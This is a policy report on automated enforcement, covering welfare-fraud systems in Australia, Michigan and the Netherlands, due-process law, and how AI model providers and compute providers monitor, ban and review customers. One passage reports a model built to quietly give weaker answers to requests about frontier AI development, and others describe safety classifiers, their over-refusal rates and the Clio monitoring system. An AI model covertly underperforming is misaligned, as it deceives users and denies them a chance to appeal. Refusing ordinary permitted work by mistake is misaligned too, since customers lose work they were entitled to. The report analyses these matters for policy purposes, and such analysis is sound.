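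The refunds and settlements come to about A$1.4 billion, while the package of measures that included Robodebt was supposed to save A$1.7 billion over five years. Correcting the mistakes also requires much of the human work that automation had avoided. SBS reports that about 125,000 people have registered for the new settlement, so administering it could cost up to A$480 per claimant. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* puts the first individually assessed payments in mid-2028, almost nine years after the scheme ended.

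### Automated fraud findings in Michigan

Michigan's unemployment agency used software called MiDAS to accuse people of fraud between October 2013 and August 2015. MiDAS cost $52 million and used fixed rules rather than machine learning. It compared the wages that employers reported with claimants' benefit records and sent a questionnaire when it found a discrepancy. According to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al* (2020), claimants had 10 days to answer online or 14 days by post. Missing the deadline or choosing certain multiple-choice answers led to a fraud finding, according to the Sixth Circuit's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023).

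MiDAS also appears to have spread income across weeks, much like Robodebt's averaging. Midpage, a site that summarises court cases, lists this among the causes of MiDAS's false positives. But a fraud finding requires intent to deceive as well as an overpayment. An unanswered questionnaire is very weak evidence of intent, since the claimant may never have seen it.

The penalty was four times the alleged overpayment, so a person accused of wrongly receiving $3,000 could face a $12,000 penalty as well as repayment. The agency collected these sums by taking wages and tax refunds. *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024) reports that people lost homes and cars and went bankrupt.

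An initial state review found that 93% of the computer's fraud determinations were wrong. A later and larger review, which Robert Charette reported in *IEEE Spectrum* (2018), found that 85% of 40,195 fully automated cases were wrong, as were 44% of another 22,589 cases in which staff had taken some part. Together, these rates imply about 44,000 false findings.

Appealing on time did not always stop the agency from collecting money. In December 2014 the agency told Grant Bauserman that he owed $19,910. He appealed online before the deadline, but the state's hearing office sent the case back to the agency, which took his tax refund in June 2015. In September the agency accepted that he had been entitled to his benefits, and it later returned the money. Others missed the deadline because they had not received proper notice, a problem that the state auditor identified in 2016, according to Open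 Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017).

Bauserman and other claimants sued. The agency argued that they should have used the appeals available under unemployment law. In *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court rejected this argument by four votes to three and held that people can claim damages from the state for violations of their constitutional rights if no other remedy is adequate. Two dissenting judges thought that only the legislature could create such a right. The third would have applied an older test and refused damages in this case. In January 2024 a court approved a $20 million settlement for about 3,000 people, more than eight years after the agency stopped the automatic findings.

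### Risk scores and full repayment in the Netherlands

The Dutch tax authority paid childcare benefit in advance and later checked whether parents had been entitled to it. In 2013 it began using a self-learning model to score applications for the risk of errors and fraud. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that the model's inputs included whether an applicant had Dutch nationality. Officials manually reviewed the applications with the highest scores but could not see why the scores were high. The Dutch data protection authority concluded in 2020 that the tax authority's use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory, and later fined it €2.75 million.

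Parents had to pay part of their childcare costs themselves, and a small mistake could lose them the whole benefit. If a mother received €10,000 in benefit, owed €1,000 of her own and had proof of paying only €800, the authority could reclaim the full €10,000 because of the missing €200. The country's highest court for such cases accepted this approach until October 2019, so a parent who managed to appeal before then would probably have lost.

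A parliamentary inquiry published its findings as *Unprecedented Injustice* in December 2020, and the government resigned the following month. The authorities have since recognised about 40,000 parents as victims. The risk model caused only part of the harm. Many families came under suspicion because investigators targeted whole childcare agencies and treated all their customers as possible fraudsters.

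### Where each system failed

The three cases combine faults that need different remedies: a wrong inference, a flag that officials treated as a decision, and an appeal process that people could not use.

| | Wrong inference | Flag treated as a decision | Appeal that people could not use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Average income stood in for actual income | No adequate reply led to a debt | Letters went to old addresses, and tribunal rulings did not change the scheme |
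| MiDAS | A discrepancy or missed deadline stood in for intent to deceive | The software issued fraud findings itself | Many people learned of the finding after the deadline |
| Dutch childcare benefit | Small irregularities stood in for fraud | Officials reviewed scores without seeing the reasons | Courts upheld full repayment for years |

Correcting any one fault would have limited the damage from the others. If the Australian government had used averages only to decide whom to contact, errors from averaging would have led to unnecessary letters instead of debts. If MiDAS had sent notices reliably and the agency had waited for the outcome of appeals, fewer people would have lost money over false findings. The Dutch rule was also disproportionate, because a parent could lose a year's benefit even if the authority was right about the missing payment.

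### What due process requires

American courts decide how much procedure the government owes a person by using a test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). The Supreme Court named three factors:

- the private interest at stake;
- the risk of a mistaken decision under the existing procedure, and how much another safeguard would reduce it;
- the government's interest, including the cost of the safeguard.

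George Eldridge had lost his disability benefits without an oral hearing. The Court ruled that the hearing could come afterwards, partly because disability benefits did not depend on financial need and the decisions rested largely on medical reports. Eldridge had also received reasons and a chance to reply in writing before his payments stopped. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Court had required a hearing before officials cut off welfare, because recipients might have nothing else to live on.

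The test can be written as a rough calculation. A hearing should come before the penalty if:

**m × r × L > C + (1 − m) × D**

Here *m* is the share of flags that are mistaken, *r* is the share of those mistakes a hearing would catch, and *L* is the loss to a wrongly penalised firm. *C* is the cost of the hearing to both sides, and *D* is the harm a real breach would do during the delay. Judges do not put numbers on these factors. Soon after the ruling, the legal scholar Jerry Mashaw criticised the test for focusing on accuracy and cost while neglecting values such as dignity and equality.

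Danielle Citron argued in *Technological Due Process* (2008) that the test also works badly for automated systems when courts apply it one case at a time. Hiring an expert to examine the software may look too expensive in a dispute over one person's benefits. But if the expert finds a faulty rule, correcting it protects everyone else the software assesses. In Colorado, programmers built more than 900 incorrect rules into a benefits system, in effect changing the law without public debate.

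Citron proposed that systems keep an audit trail of the facts and rules behind each decision, so that notices can give real reasons. She also wanted agencies to test their software and publish its code, and she wanted hearing officers to explain in detail any reliance on a computer's findings. Robodebt's debt notices did not explain how the department had calculated the debt, so recipients were unlikely to spot the income averaging.

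European data protection law restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. When it allows them, it generally requires safeguards such as human intervention and a chance to contest the result. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in *SCHUFA* (2023) that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. An authority therefore cannot always avoid these rules by having an official approve the score.

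This protection covers people rather than companies, so the CV-screening company could not use it, although a self-employed developer might. But under the EU's 2019 regulation on market surveillance, which the AI Act applies to AI systems, an authority must give the company its reasons and normally at least 10 working days to reply before ordering corrective action. In an emergency, the authority can act first but must hear the company as soon as possible afterwards. The AI Act also requires due process and access to a court when authorities impose penalties.

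American companies have constitutional protection too. Michigan's constitution expressly gives "firms" and "corporations" a right to fair treatment in government investigations. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) explains that the US Supreme Court's 2024 *Jarkesy* ruling moved some federal civil penalties from agencies' own tribunals to courts and juries. A federal agency that wanted to automate such fines would still have to prove contested cases in court.

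### A small AI firm facing a warning, a fine or loss of service

In the earlier example of 100,000 deployers, 73% of flags were mistaken. Suppose a hearing takes four hours of an official's time and ten hours of the firm's, at €50 an hour, so that *C* is €700. If the hearing catches 90% of mistakes, its expected benefit is about 0.66 times the loss from a mistaken penalty.

A private warning might cost the CV-screening company €50 for an hour of work, so holding a hearing before every warning would waste money. A hearing before a mistaken €10,000 fine has an expected benefit of about €6,600, far more than the hearing costs. The authority also loses little by waiting for the hearing, since the fine punishes past conduct.

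Suspending the company's only product is harder to judge. With a turnover of €2 million, the company would lose about €38,000 in sales during a one-week suspension, so hearing the company first has an expected benefit of about €25,000. If a real breach would do €20,000 of harm in that week, the right side of the inequality is about €6,100, and the authority should hold the hearing first. If the breach would do €200,000 of harm, the right side is about €54,700, and the authority should suspend the product first and hold the hearing immediately afterwards.

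A graduated system would apply these differences in advance. Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite recommended in *Responsive Regulation* (1992) that regulators start with persuasion and move to harsher measures only if milder ones fail. For flagged AI deployers, the steps might look like this:

| Response | What the authority needs first | The firm's chance to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Private warning | A specific discrepancy | An optional reply, with no penalty for silence |
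| Formal request for information | An official's check that the rule probably applies | A deadline, a named contact and extra time on request |
| Public warning or fine | Evidence of a breach beyond the flag itself | Reasons and a hearing beforehand, then an independent appeal |
| Suspension or loss of service | Evidence that a milder measure would not prevent the harm | A hearing beforehand, or immediately afterwards in an emergency |

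Software could send the private warnings by itself. Some firms would ignore them, as many American taxpayers ignored the IRS's soft notices, so the authority would need the capacity to follow up. It could penalise a firm for not answering a formal request, but it would still need evidence before concluding that the firm had broken another rule.

Due process generally binds public authorities. If a model provider cuts off a customer on its own initiative, the customer's rights depend mainly on the contract and on consumer or competition law. If an authority ordered the cutoff, it would have to give the customer a fair procedure, and it should not be able to avoid this duty by asking the provider informally.

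A small firm, like a benefit claimant, may have no lawyer, miss a message sent to an old address, or be unable to find out how the software reached its result. It may also, for innocent reasons, no longer have the evidence. The AI Act's minimum period for keeping logs is six months, and the Australian department had advised people to keep payslips for the same period. If an authority asks a shop about a hiring tool it used two years ago, the shop may have lawfully deleted the records that would clear it.

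The comparison fails in other respects. A company can insure itself, spread its costs over many customers and, in the worst case, close without leaving its owners personally liable, while a benefit claimant may be unable to buy food. A company that sells a high-risk AI system also has a legal duty to document it, so asking for the documents does not reverse the burden of proof. Failing to produce them can be a breach in itself, but it does not prove that the system discriminates.

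If a welfare agency overlooks an overpayment, the government loses money that it can often recover later, whereas if an AI regulator overlooks a biased hiring tool, rejected applicants bear the loss and may never find out. This justifies acting faster against some AI products than against people who may owe money. But wrongly suspending a product can also hurt its customers, since several thousand shops could lose the CV-screening software.

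### Whether human review prevents mistakes

Government Technology reported that Michigan kept using MiDAS after 2015 but required a person to verify fraud findings. Human review is the usual remedy for automated mistakes, and it can help. Michigan's error rate was 44% when staff had been involved and 85% when they had not, though the two groups may have contained different kinds of cases. An error rate of 44% is still far too high for accusations of fraud.

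Reviewers cannot correct a bad rule if their instructions require them to apply it. Before the Robodebt system went online, staff handled each case manually, but they still used tax records to raise debts against people who did not reply, an inference just as weak as the automated system's.

People can also become less attentive when they expect a machine to find problems, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested this with a simulated flight task in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999). Participants with a generally reliable computer aid noticed 59% of the events it failed to flag, while participants without the aid noticed 97% of the same events. In a 2022 paper, Ben Green reviewed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that people are generally unable to provide the oversight these policies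 expect, and that requiring it can make flawed systems seem safer than they are.

Other evidence is more encouraging. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova (2020) studied workers in Pennsylvania who screened reports of child abuse with the help of a risk score. A technical fault had produced some incorrect scores, and the workers were less likely to follow the software's recommendation in those cases. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) ran three experiments in the Netherlands, one of them with civil servants, and found no general tendency to trust an algorithm's advice more than a human expert's.

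The Pennsylvania workers had information about each call besides the score. Dutch officials reviewing applications that the model had rated high-risk had no explanation for the rating. Review is therefore likely to work better when reviewers have independent evidence and enough time to read it. Someone reviewing a flagged AI deployer would need to see the web page, test results or supplier's report that led to the flag, along with the firm's reply.

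The quality of review makes a large difference to the earlier example, in which software correctly flags 1,800 firms and wrongly flags 4,900. If reviewers confirm all the correct flags, the results are:

| Share of false flags that reviewers catch | Firms wrongly penalised | Share of penalties that are mistaken |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4,900 | 73% |
| 50% | 2,450 | 58% |
| 90% | 490 | 21% |

An authority can estimate the share of false flags that reviewers approve by secretly adding cases it knows to be false to their queue. If they approve 30 out of 100, they would probably approve about 1,470 of the 4,900 false flags. The authority should also record which rule caused the mistake in each successful appeal. After several defeats on the same point, it could suspend that rule for every firm. The Australian government did not suspend income averaging after losing about 29 tribunal cases over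 it.

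## Monitoring deployers through the model provider's API

Many small AI deployers pay for access to another company's model, and the companies that sell access to the leading models already monitor these customers and cut some of them off. One provider can monitor thousands of deployers with the same software, without visiting them or asking them to file reports. But it does so to enforce its own usage policy rather than the law, and the main recourse for a deployer banned by mistake is its contract with the provider.

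### What a provider can see

When the CV-screening company asks a model to score an applicant, its software sends the company's instructions and the text of the CV through the API. The provider's computers process both and send back a score.

| Fact about the CV-screening company | Does API traffic reveal it to the model provider? |
|---|---|
| Account holder, payment details and number of requests | Yes |
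| Instructions, CVs and scores | Yes, though some contracts bar the provider from storing them |
| Which shop a request serves | Only if the company passes on an identifier |
| Whether the shop's manager followed the score | No |
| Whether the company keeps logs and has competent people in charge | No |

A provider may also struggle to connect a product with an account. In December 2025 a journalist asked OpenAI about the toymaker Alilo. According to Ars Technica's *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*, OpenAI replied that it had no direct relationship with Alilo and had seen no API activity from the company's domain. It was still investigating whether Alilo used its API.

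### Checks at sign-up

Most providers ask new customers for very little information. The US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, tested the sign-up process at five of them for a March 2026 report. *Children’s Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them*, by Landymore, reports that OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked only for basic information, such as an email address and a credit card number. Only Anthropic asked what the testers planned to build and whether it was for minors. PIRG then built a chatbot imitating a children's teddy bear on three of the platforms, in under 15 minutes each.

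Providers check customers more carefully when they consider a model dangerous. To use OpenAI's specialist cybersecurity models, a customer must pass a review. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, approval covers only a particular organisation, project and model.

Other checks concern where a customer comes from. Under the version of its policy in effect from 12 November 2026, Anthropic refuses overseas companies controlled from unsupported regions such as China, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access*. Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026) reports complaints from people who say they lost their accounts after proving their identity with Russian documents. Such checks establish who a customer is, but not whether its product is safe or legal.

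### Classifiers and thresholds

Once a customer has an account, software monitors what it sends. Anthropic runs several classifiers at once, each a version of its Claude model that looks for one kind of violation, according to Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026). To detect known child abuse images, it uses a simpler method that compares a digital fingerprint of each uploaded file with a database. Like the matching of tax records, this does not require interpreting what a customer meant. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) attributes 12,614 of its 15,079 child-safety reports in the first half of 2026 to such matches.

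OpenAI's *Safety checks* describes what happens when a business customer's requests appear to seek dangerous biological or chemical information. Software assigns each request a risk level. If an organisation repeatedly reaches a high level, OpenAI returns an error and emails a warning. If the requests continue, usually for seven days, OpenAI cuts off the organisation's access to the model.

A customer can reduce this risk by attaching a coded identifier for each end user to its requests. OpenAI can then block one user instead of the whole organisation. If one shop manager misused the CV-screening software, several thousand other shops could keep using it. OpenAI recommends identifiers but does not require them. It currently has no way to unblock an identifier, so a mistaken block may be permanent.

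Published error rates mostly concern single requests rather than accounts. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic tested filters on 10,000 artificial attempts to obtain dangerous information. The filters reduced the attempts' success rate from 86% to 4.4%, but raised the refusal rate for ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7%. A successor in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic and used about a fortieth of the computing power of a baseline design.

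Even a refusal rate of 0.05% matters to a business with many requests. If all of those refusals were mistakes, a deployer that sent 10,000 harmless requests a month could expect five false flags. If the errors were independent, it would have a 99% chance of at least one. A provider that closed accounts after a single flag would soon lose almost every customer of this size. Waiting for repeated flags solves much of the problem, but busy firms are still at a disadvantage unless the provider adjusts the limit for volume.

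### Clio and the search for unexpected patterns

Classifiers look for violations that their designers anticipated. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe a system that Anthropic built to find patterns nobody had specified in advance, without making staff read private conversations. It has five steps:

1. A model extracts attributes of each conversation, such as its topic, and leaves out private details.
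2. Software turns each topic into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and groups similar ones with a standard method called k-means clustering.
3. A model reads examples from each group and writes a title and summary.
4. Software and a model arrange the groups into a hierarchy, from broad categories to narrow tasks.
5. Analysts explore the groups on a map, which they can colour by features such as size or growth.

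If many people asked Claude to score job applicants, an analyst would see a group whose title described that task, but no CVs. Clio discards groups with too few accounts or conversations, and a model removes any summary that still contains private information. Clio's definition of private information covers people and small organisations, such as a 15-person business. In this mode, Clio would therefore hide the six-person CV-screening company by design.

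The team tested Clio on 19,476 artificial conversations with known topics. Clio put 94% of them in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. In an audit of 5,000 real conversations, it produced no groups containing private data.

Analysing 100,000 conversations cost $48.81. At that price, a provider could analyse 10,000 requests from each of 100,000 deployers for about $490,000 a month, or $4.90 per deployer. Long documents would cost more, but model prices have fallen since 2024, which would reduce the total.

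When Anthropic uses Clio for safety investigations, it turns off the minimum group size and the final privacy check, and authorised staff can trace results to individual accounts. It runs this version on part of the traffic from customers who buy API access directly, but excludes some organisations whose contracts bar it from keeping their data. Anthropic used Clio to find a large set of accounts generating search-engine spam, although no individual conversation broke its rules. It also found accounts reselling access to Claude without permission.

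Tamkin and colleagues also used Clio to look for mistakes by Anthropic's classifiers. They had a model rate how concerning each conversation was. Each group's average rating had a correlation of 0.71 with the share of its conversations that the classifiers had flagged. The classifiers often wrongly flagged requests for help with CVs and job applications, which are similar to the material the CV-screening company sends all day. This may be because such requests contain so much personal information.

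The classifiers also appear to have missed violations. They flagged only 60% of conversations in a group asking for novels with extreme sexual and violent content, and 31% in a group about unrestricted role-play on sensitive themes. These figures are not exact measures of missed violations, because the study treated another model's ratings as the truth. Clio cannot find rare behaviour, so it could miss a serious violation by one small deployer.

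Anthropic has since used Clio for economic research. Its Economic Index, launched in February 2025, tracks the kinds of work people give to Claude. The September 2025 edition added API traffic from businesses, and more editions followed in 2026.

*Urania* (2025), by Daogao Liu and colleagues, proposes a system related to Clio that protects privacy through differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one conversation can affect the published result. Clio offers no such guarantee, and *CLIOPATRA* (2026) presents a method for extracting private information from Clio's summaries. A regulator that receives these summaries should not assume they are anonymous.

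### Investigation, penalties and appeals

Tamkin and colleagues write that Anthropic does not ban accounts automatically based on Clio's groups alone. A few designated staff can read the flagged conversations first. OpenAI's investigators also use public information from outside the API. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes one network it banned, a fake dating agency that targeted young men in Indonesia and combined manual prompting with an automated chatbot.

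A provider cannot investigate every case this thoroughly. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, and investigating each for 15 minutes would have taken nearly 1,700 staff-years.

Penalties range from a warning to account closure. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) says that staff "may" review flagged content and that the company "may" tell customers the reasons for its decision, but it guarantees neither. OpenAI's customers can appeal by email or through support. Anthropic's customers appeal by filling in a form, and Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* promises a reply as soon as possible but gives no deadline.

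### Why reversals do not measure mistakes

Anthropic publishes more about its bans than OpenAI does. The figures below come from Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025), its successor *System Trust and Reporting* (2025), and the January and July 2026 editions of that page.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans reversed | Reversals as a share of appeals | Reversals as a share of bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
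| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4% | 0.1% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | about 1,000 | 3% | 0.1% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% | 0.1% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% | 0.4% |

Between the last two periods, bans rose about eightfold and reversals about 25-fold. The rise could reflect more users, more automated sign-ups, stricter enforcement or a combination of these. Anthropic does not break the totals down by reason or type of customer, so the number of small businesses among the banned accounts is unknown.

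OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* gives no totals for bans or appeals. For the same six months, it lists 126,597 child-safety reports and 794 government requests for user data. OpenAI also files EU reports on content moderation, but these are not comparable with Anthropic's count of banned accounts because, according to OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*, they count warnings as suspensions and can record several actions for one piece of content.

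The table's 0.4% figure doesn't show what share of Anthropic's bans were mistaken, or what its false positive rate is. Suppose a provider has 1 million compliant accounts and 10,000 that break its rules. It bans 9,000 of the rule-breakers and, by mistake, 1,000 compliant accounts. Fifty of the wrongly banned users appeal, and 40 win.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reversals as a share of bans | 40 / 10,000 | 0.4% |
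| Share of bans that were mistaken | 1,000 / 10,000 | 10% |
| False positive rate | 1,000 / 1,000,000 | 0.1% |

The share of bans reversed would equal the share that were mistaken only if everyone wrongly banned appealed and the provider decided every appeal correctly. Anthropic received appeals for about 3.5% of the accounts it banned in early 2026. If the appealed bans had been typical, about 1.2 million of the 11.4 million bans would have been mistaken. The appealed bans probably were not typical, since someone running thousands of spam accounts has little reason to contest each ban. But many innocent customers may also give up or move to another provider instead of appealing.

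Anthropic could better estimate how many bans are mistaken by having independent reviewers re-examine a random sample of bans, including those that nobody appealed. To calculate the false positive rate, it would also need the number of compliant accounts.

### Businesses banned by mistake

In April 2026 Anthropic cut off more than 60 staff accounts at Belo, an Argentine financial technology company. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic nuked a company's access to Claude* (2026) reports that Anthropic did not say in its email which rule Belo had broken, and that Belo could appeal only through an online form. Belo regained access about 15 hours later, after complaints on social media. NDTV's *Anthropic's Claude Shut Down Firm Without Explanation, Claims CTO And Issues Warning* describes the suspension as a false positive. If 60 employees each lost eight hours of work, at the €50 an hour assumed earlier,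 the suspension cost Belo €24,000.

An anonymous and unconfirmed post by alpinisme, in *Anthropic bans orgs without warning*, describes a similar ban on about 70 people at an agricultural technology company. The company's separate API account kept working and Anthropic kept billing for it, but none of the account's administrators could log in to check usage or costs. A day and a half later, the company was still waiting for a reply.

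OpenAI has made similar mistakes. In October 2026 it closed the account of a security researcher who had used its tools to study the software in their own Samsung television. The researcher lost about $500 in credit and waited 11 days for OpenAI to apologize and restore the account, according to 凤凰网's *禁令解封！拆自家电视被封号，11天后OpenAI低头道歉，Anthropic不听* (2026).

One fault can also affect many customers at once. OpenAI reported on its status page that an error had wrongly suspended some accounts. IsDown's copy of the notices, *Some users may experience issues accessing ChatGPT and Codex* (2026), dates the incident to 5 June and shows that OpenAI took about four hours to announce that it had restored access.

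None of these cases clearly involved a deployer whose own product stopped working, which would usually be worse.

### Private enforcement

The main legal objection is that a provider can penalize a deployer as severely as a regulator could, without having to give it a hearing first. The EU's Digital Services Act gives users of online platforms a right to complain about certain moderation decisions and to take disputes to an independent body. But OpenAI's report includes ChatGPT, its search function and its developer forum, but not the API, and Anthropic's covers only parts of its Claude.ai chatbot. Someone who uses ChatGPT at home may therefore have better appeal rights than a company whose only product depends on the API.

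Providers can reply that they need to act quickly and should be free to refuse customers who use their models for fraud. A provider can stop a harmful product within minutes, while an authority that had to gather evidence and hold a hearing might take months. Lawmakers could preserve that speed and still require the provider to name the rule, answer appeals by a deadline and accept independent review. If each of the 398,000 appeals to Anthropic in early 2026 took 15 minutes, the work would have occupied about 59 people for a year. That is a substantial cost, but far less than reviewing every ban.

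### Confidential data

Monitoring exposes a deployer's confidential instructions and its customers' data to the provider. Applicants who send a CV to a shop may not expect a model provider's staff to read it. The deployer may also worry about trade secrets, since some model providers sell competing products.

An authority could avoid seeing most of this material by asking the provider only for the names of customers that appear to run hiring tools. It could then compare those names with the EU's database of high-risk systems. The CVs would stay with the provider, whose software would still have to analyse them.

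The list would contain mistakes. Suppose 2,000 of a provider's 100,000 business customers run hiring tools. If the provider's classifier recognises 90% of them and mislabels 1% of the others, the list would have 2,780 names, 1,800 of them correct. Asking customers at sign-up what they plan to build, as Anthropic asked PIRG, would be cheaper and less intrusive. The provider could then use the classifier mainly to flag customers whose traffic did not match their answers.

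### Customers and competitors

A provider earns money from its customers, which may make it slow to look for problems. In November 2025 PIRG found that Kumma, a talking teddy bear made by FoloToy in Singapore, told researchers how to find and light matches and discussed sexual matters in detail. OpenAI suspended FoloToy only after PIRG's outside test, although it told NPR that it monitors every developer using its API (*Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn*, 2025). Futurism reports that FoloToy had used its own content filters instead of the ones OpenAI offers.

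The bear was back on sale within weeks, and its web portal offered customers two of OpenAI's newest models, Landymore reports in *OpenAI Restores GPT Access for Teddy Bear That Recommended Pills and Knives*. In March 2026 OpenAI told PIRG that the suspension was still in force, but FoloToy still claimed to offer the models. Outsiders could not tell whether FoloToy's claim was false or OpenAI's ban had not fully worked.

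A provider can also use monitoring to hinder rivals. In June 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its new model, Claude Fable 5, would quietly give weaker answers to requests about developing cutting-edge AI. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the company expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic and said it would avoid helping the actors most willing to break its terms. Critics objected that Anthropic could still use the full model for its own research. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, said the policy strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour.

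After the protests, Anthropic apologised and made the restriction visible to users. This mattered because customers cannot appeal if they do not know that a provider has weakened an answer.

Anthropic had also briefly suspended the account of Peter Steinberger, who created a popular AI agent framework. He had criticised Anthropic's pricing and now works at OpenAI. Shopifreaks' *Anthropic briefly suspended OpenClaw creator Peter Steinberger’s account for suspicious activity* (2026) reports that the company restored the account within hours. This may have been an ordinary error, but outsiders cannot check. Competition law may help if a dominant provider abuses its position, though a small firm could close before a case ended. Independent auditors with access to the provider's rules and a sample of its decisions could detect favouritism sooner.

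### What the law required in 2026

Model providers monitor their API customers mostly by choice. Neither EU nor US federal law imposes a general duty on providers to monitor these customers for breaches of AI rules or to report any they find, though China comes closer to imposing one.

| Law | What it requires of model providers |
|---|---|
| US federal law on child sexual abuse material | Online services must report such material to a national clearinghouse once they know of it, but need not search for it |
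| EU Digital Services Act | Hosting services must report suspected crimes that threaten someone's life or safety; governments may not impose a general duty to monitor |
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models must give documentation to companies that build on them; those with the most capable models must also manage systemic risks and report serious incidents |
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Large developers of frontier models must publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents |
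| China's 2023 measures on generative AI | Providers that discover users breaking the law must act against them, for example by restricting or ending service, then keep records and report to the authorities |

The Chinese measures apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, including through an API. They require providers to act on what they discover and to report it, which comes close to using model providers as inspectors. A provider has good reason to report doubtful cases, because it faces the penalty for failing to report, while a mistaken report mostly harms its customer.

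The American and European duties to report incidents might require a provider to report that its model had helped someone cause a disaster, but not that the CV-screening company had failed to register. To use API monitoring to enforce ordinary AI rules, lawmakers would need to specify which facts providers must report, how certain they must be before reporting and what the deployer can do about an error.

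### Self-hosted open-weight models

API monitoring does not cover deployers that run an open-weight model on their own computers. PIRG considered this a possible explanation for FoloToy's claims, since OpenAI also publishes open-weight models. The CV-screening company might choose such a model simply to save money or keep applicants' data in-house.

Monitoring through the API misses deployers that host their own models, which can greatly reduce the share of breaches it detects. Suppose it catches 90% of breaches by API customers. If deployers that host their own models commit 30% of all breaches, it catches 63% of the total. If they commit half, it catches 45%.

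Stricter monitoring might widen the gap by giving firms another reason to leave the provider's API. After the Belo ban, many commenters suggested that companies run their own models, though Tom's Hardware noted that this requires them to maintain their own infrastructure. Many firms that use open-weight models avoid that work by paying a hosting company to run the model. The hosting company can apply the same classifiers as any other provider, and lawmakers could give it the same duties.

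## Monitoring through compute providers

API monitoring misses deployers that run open-weight models, but those that rent chips still appear in a compute provider's billing records. Researchers have proposed using such records to oversee the training of the most capable models, as governments use bank records to find money launderers. The records provide much less information about small deployers, because adapting and running a model takes so little computing power.

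### Know-your-customer checks

Banks must verify their customers' identities, find out who ultimately owns the companies they serve, and report suspicious activity. These are known as know-your-customer (KYC) duties. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed that the US government impose similar duties on compute providers:

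1. The government sets a threshold, measured in operations (single additions or multiplications). Egan and Heim suggested the amount used to train models such as GPT-4, so that only a handful of models would reach it.
2. Compute providers track each customer's use and begin their checks before the customer reaches the threshold.
3. The customer supplies proof of incorporation, the names of its directors and owners, and a general description of what the computing power is for. The provider verifies what it can against government registers.
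4. The provider reports customers that match a "high-risk" profile, for example because their funding is unclear or they want far more computing power than today's leading models needed.
5. The provider keeps records and refuses service to customers that the government has barred.

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) describes four roles for compute providers: securing models against theft, keeping records, verifying what customers say and enforcing rules by cutting off access. Suppose a law requires developers to report large training runs, and a customer says it trained several small models instead. The provider could compare this statement with how the customer used the provider's chips and alert the regulator if the two did not match. The regulator would then have a second source of information, as the IRS does when employers report wages.

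Both proposals target frontier models. Egan and Heim leave out smaller ones because monitoring the computing power behind every AI model would capture "too much information to be useful".

In banking, financial institutions bear most of the cost of such a scheme. The 2024 US federal budget allocated $229 million to the agency that enforces the banks' duties, while American financial institutions spent an estimated $40.7 billion on financial crime compliance in 2022. Enforcement also affects whether banks comply. Egan and Heim report that few banks met their reporting duties between 1972 and 1985, when regulators did not enforce them. Reports rose sharply after a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston.

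### What a compute provider can measure

Heim and colleagues interviewed commercial compute providers and studied their privacy policies to find out what they already record.

| Information | Does the compute provider have it? | Can the customer disguise it? |
|---|---|---|
| Name, address, payment details | Yes | Much of it |
| Type and number of chips, hours of use | Yes, for billing | Hardly at all |
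| Power use and traffic between machines | Yes, for maintenance | Partly, but the work probably slows down |
| How busy each chip and its memory are | Sometimes | Partly, with the same drawback |
| Code, training data and the model's answers | No | – |

From the billing records, the provider can estimate how much computation a customer has done:

**operations = chips × peak speed × utilisation × time**

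Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips reach in practice. Assuming 100% utilisation gives an upper limit on the computation performed, which is enough to rule out most customers.

The provider can also guess what kind of work the chips are doing. Training a frontier model keeps tens of thousands of chips steadily busy with little internet traffic, while a model that serves users constantly exchanges data with them. On one research data set, software was 95% accurate at identifying which of ten types of AI model a job involved. Heim and colleagues warn that real data centres are more varied, and that even a 5% error rate may be too high if each mistake leads to a report to a regulator.

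Suppose a provider runs 10,000 jobs a year, 10 of which are frontier training runs, and its software misclassifies 5% of frontier runs and 5% of other jobs. It would find nine or ten of the frontier runs but wrongly flag about 500 other jobs, so only about 2% of the flagged jobs would be frontier runs. If only 40 of the jobs used enough chips to train a frontier model, the provider could ignore the rest. It would then wrongly flag one or two jobs, and about 86% of the flagged jobs would be frontier runs.

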